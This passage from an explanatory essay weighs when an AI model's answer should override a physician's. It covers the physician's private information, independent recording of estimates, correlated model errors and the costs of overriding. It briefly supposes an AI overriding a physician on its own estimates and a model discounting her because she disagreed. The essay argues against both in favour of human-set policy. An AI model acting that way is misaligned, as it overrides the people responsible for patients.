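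The formula gives her a 31% chance of being right when she and the model disagree. That average combines a 100% chance when she has a decisive finding with a 25% chance when she doesn't. Only about 8% of the disagreements involve a decisive finding, so ignoring the possibility would usually make little difference, but a model that did so would be wrong every time she had one. Asking her whether she saw anything that isn't in the notes could help more than a better estimate of her average.

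Researchers can test whether experts use information that a model lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) tests this for college advisers by checking whether their actions predict students' outcomes after accounting for all the data available to an algorithm. If they do, the advisers may be using information the algorithm lacks. A hospital could similarly check whether its physicians' diagnoses still predict outcomes among patients whose notes the model treats as similar. This requires many such patients, and it would show that physicians in general have useful extra information, but not that a particular physician has it today. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the most informative prediction would combine the expert's private information with the model's, which is possible only if the expert can put that information into words or data.

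### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest safeguard is to record both estimates before anyone sees the answers. This keeps the model from lowering its estimate of the physician because she disagreed with it. But the recorded estimates then leave out whatever her answer and rationale reveal. The hospital can apply the formula afterwards, but only if it has a reasonable figure for how often the physician and the model are both right.

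Recording the answers separately also matters. When Tiwari and colleagues showed language models the outside forecast first, the models' own forecasts became more accurate but moved toward the outside forecast, which cut their potential contribution to a combined forecast by about half. People also seem to move toward answers they have seen. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while committees that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't prove that seeing Sonnet's answers caused the drop.

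Someone other than the model should also grade the past answers, to prevent the circular scoring in Elga's example. Outside graders can still share the model's misconceptions, particularly if they consult it.

A separate estimator could make the comparison instead of the model. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this would sacrifice little accuracy in estimating the model's reliability, since a model has no clear advantage in predicting its own mistakes. But a second AI model would tend to share the first model's mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the models and people. An estimator built on Gemini would often make the same mistake as Sonnet and count the person's correct answer as wrong. A statistical program that used only the person's and the model's records would avoid this, but it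 couldn't read the case. Either kind of estimator would still need marked answers from the physician.

### Setting aside a person's decision

A 31% chance that the physician is right is a good reason to tell her about the disagreement, ask what she saw, or get a second opinion. These steps take little effort and allow for the possibility that she is right. Replacing her decision with the model's needs much stronger support.

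One mistake may do more harm than the other. Suppose that wrongly overriding her would do three times as much harm as wrongly leaving her decision in place. Overriding then does less harm on average only if her chance of being right is below 25%. The formula puts that chance at 31% if she is usually right 80% of the time and at 21% if she is usually right 70% of the time, so an ordinary error in estimating her reliability would reverse the choice of whether to override her.

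Accurate estimates of who is right would not be enough to settle who should decide, because a treatment decision can also depend on what the patient wants and who is responsible for the outcome. If an AI system overrode a physician because of its own estimates, people would also have to trust the estimates that the system is least able to judge.

A hospital could instead use results graded by outsiders to decide in advance that the model's answer will override the physician's in a particular kind of case, accepting a known error rate. At 31%, overriding the physician in 100 disagreements would replace about 31 correct decisions with wrong ones and 69 wrong decisions with correct ones. The hospital could weigh that tradeoff and reverse the policy if the results got worse. It could do neither if it relied on the model's estimate for a single patient.
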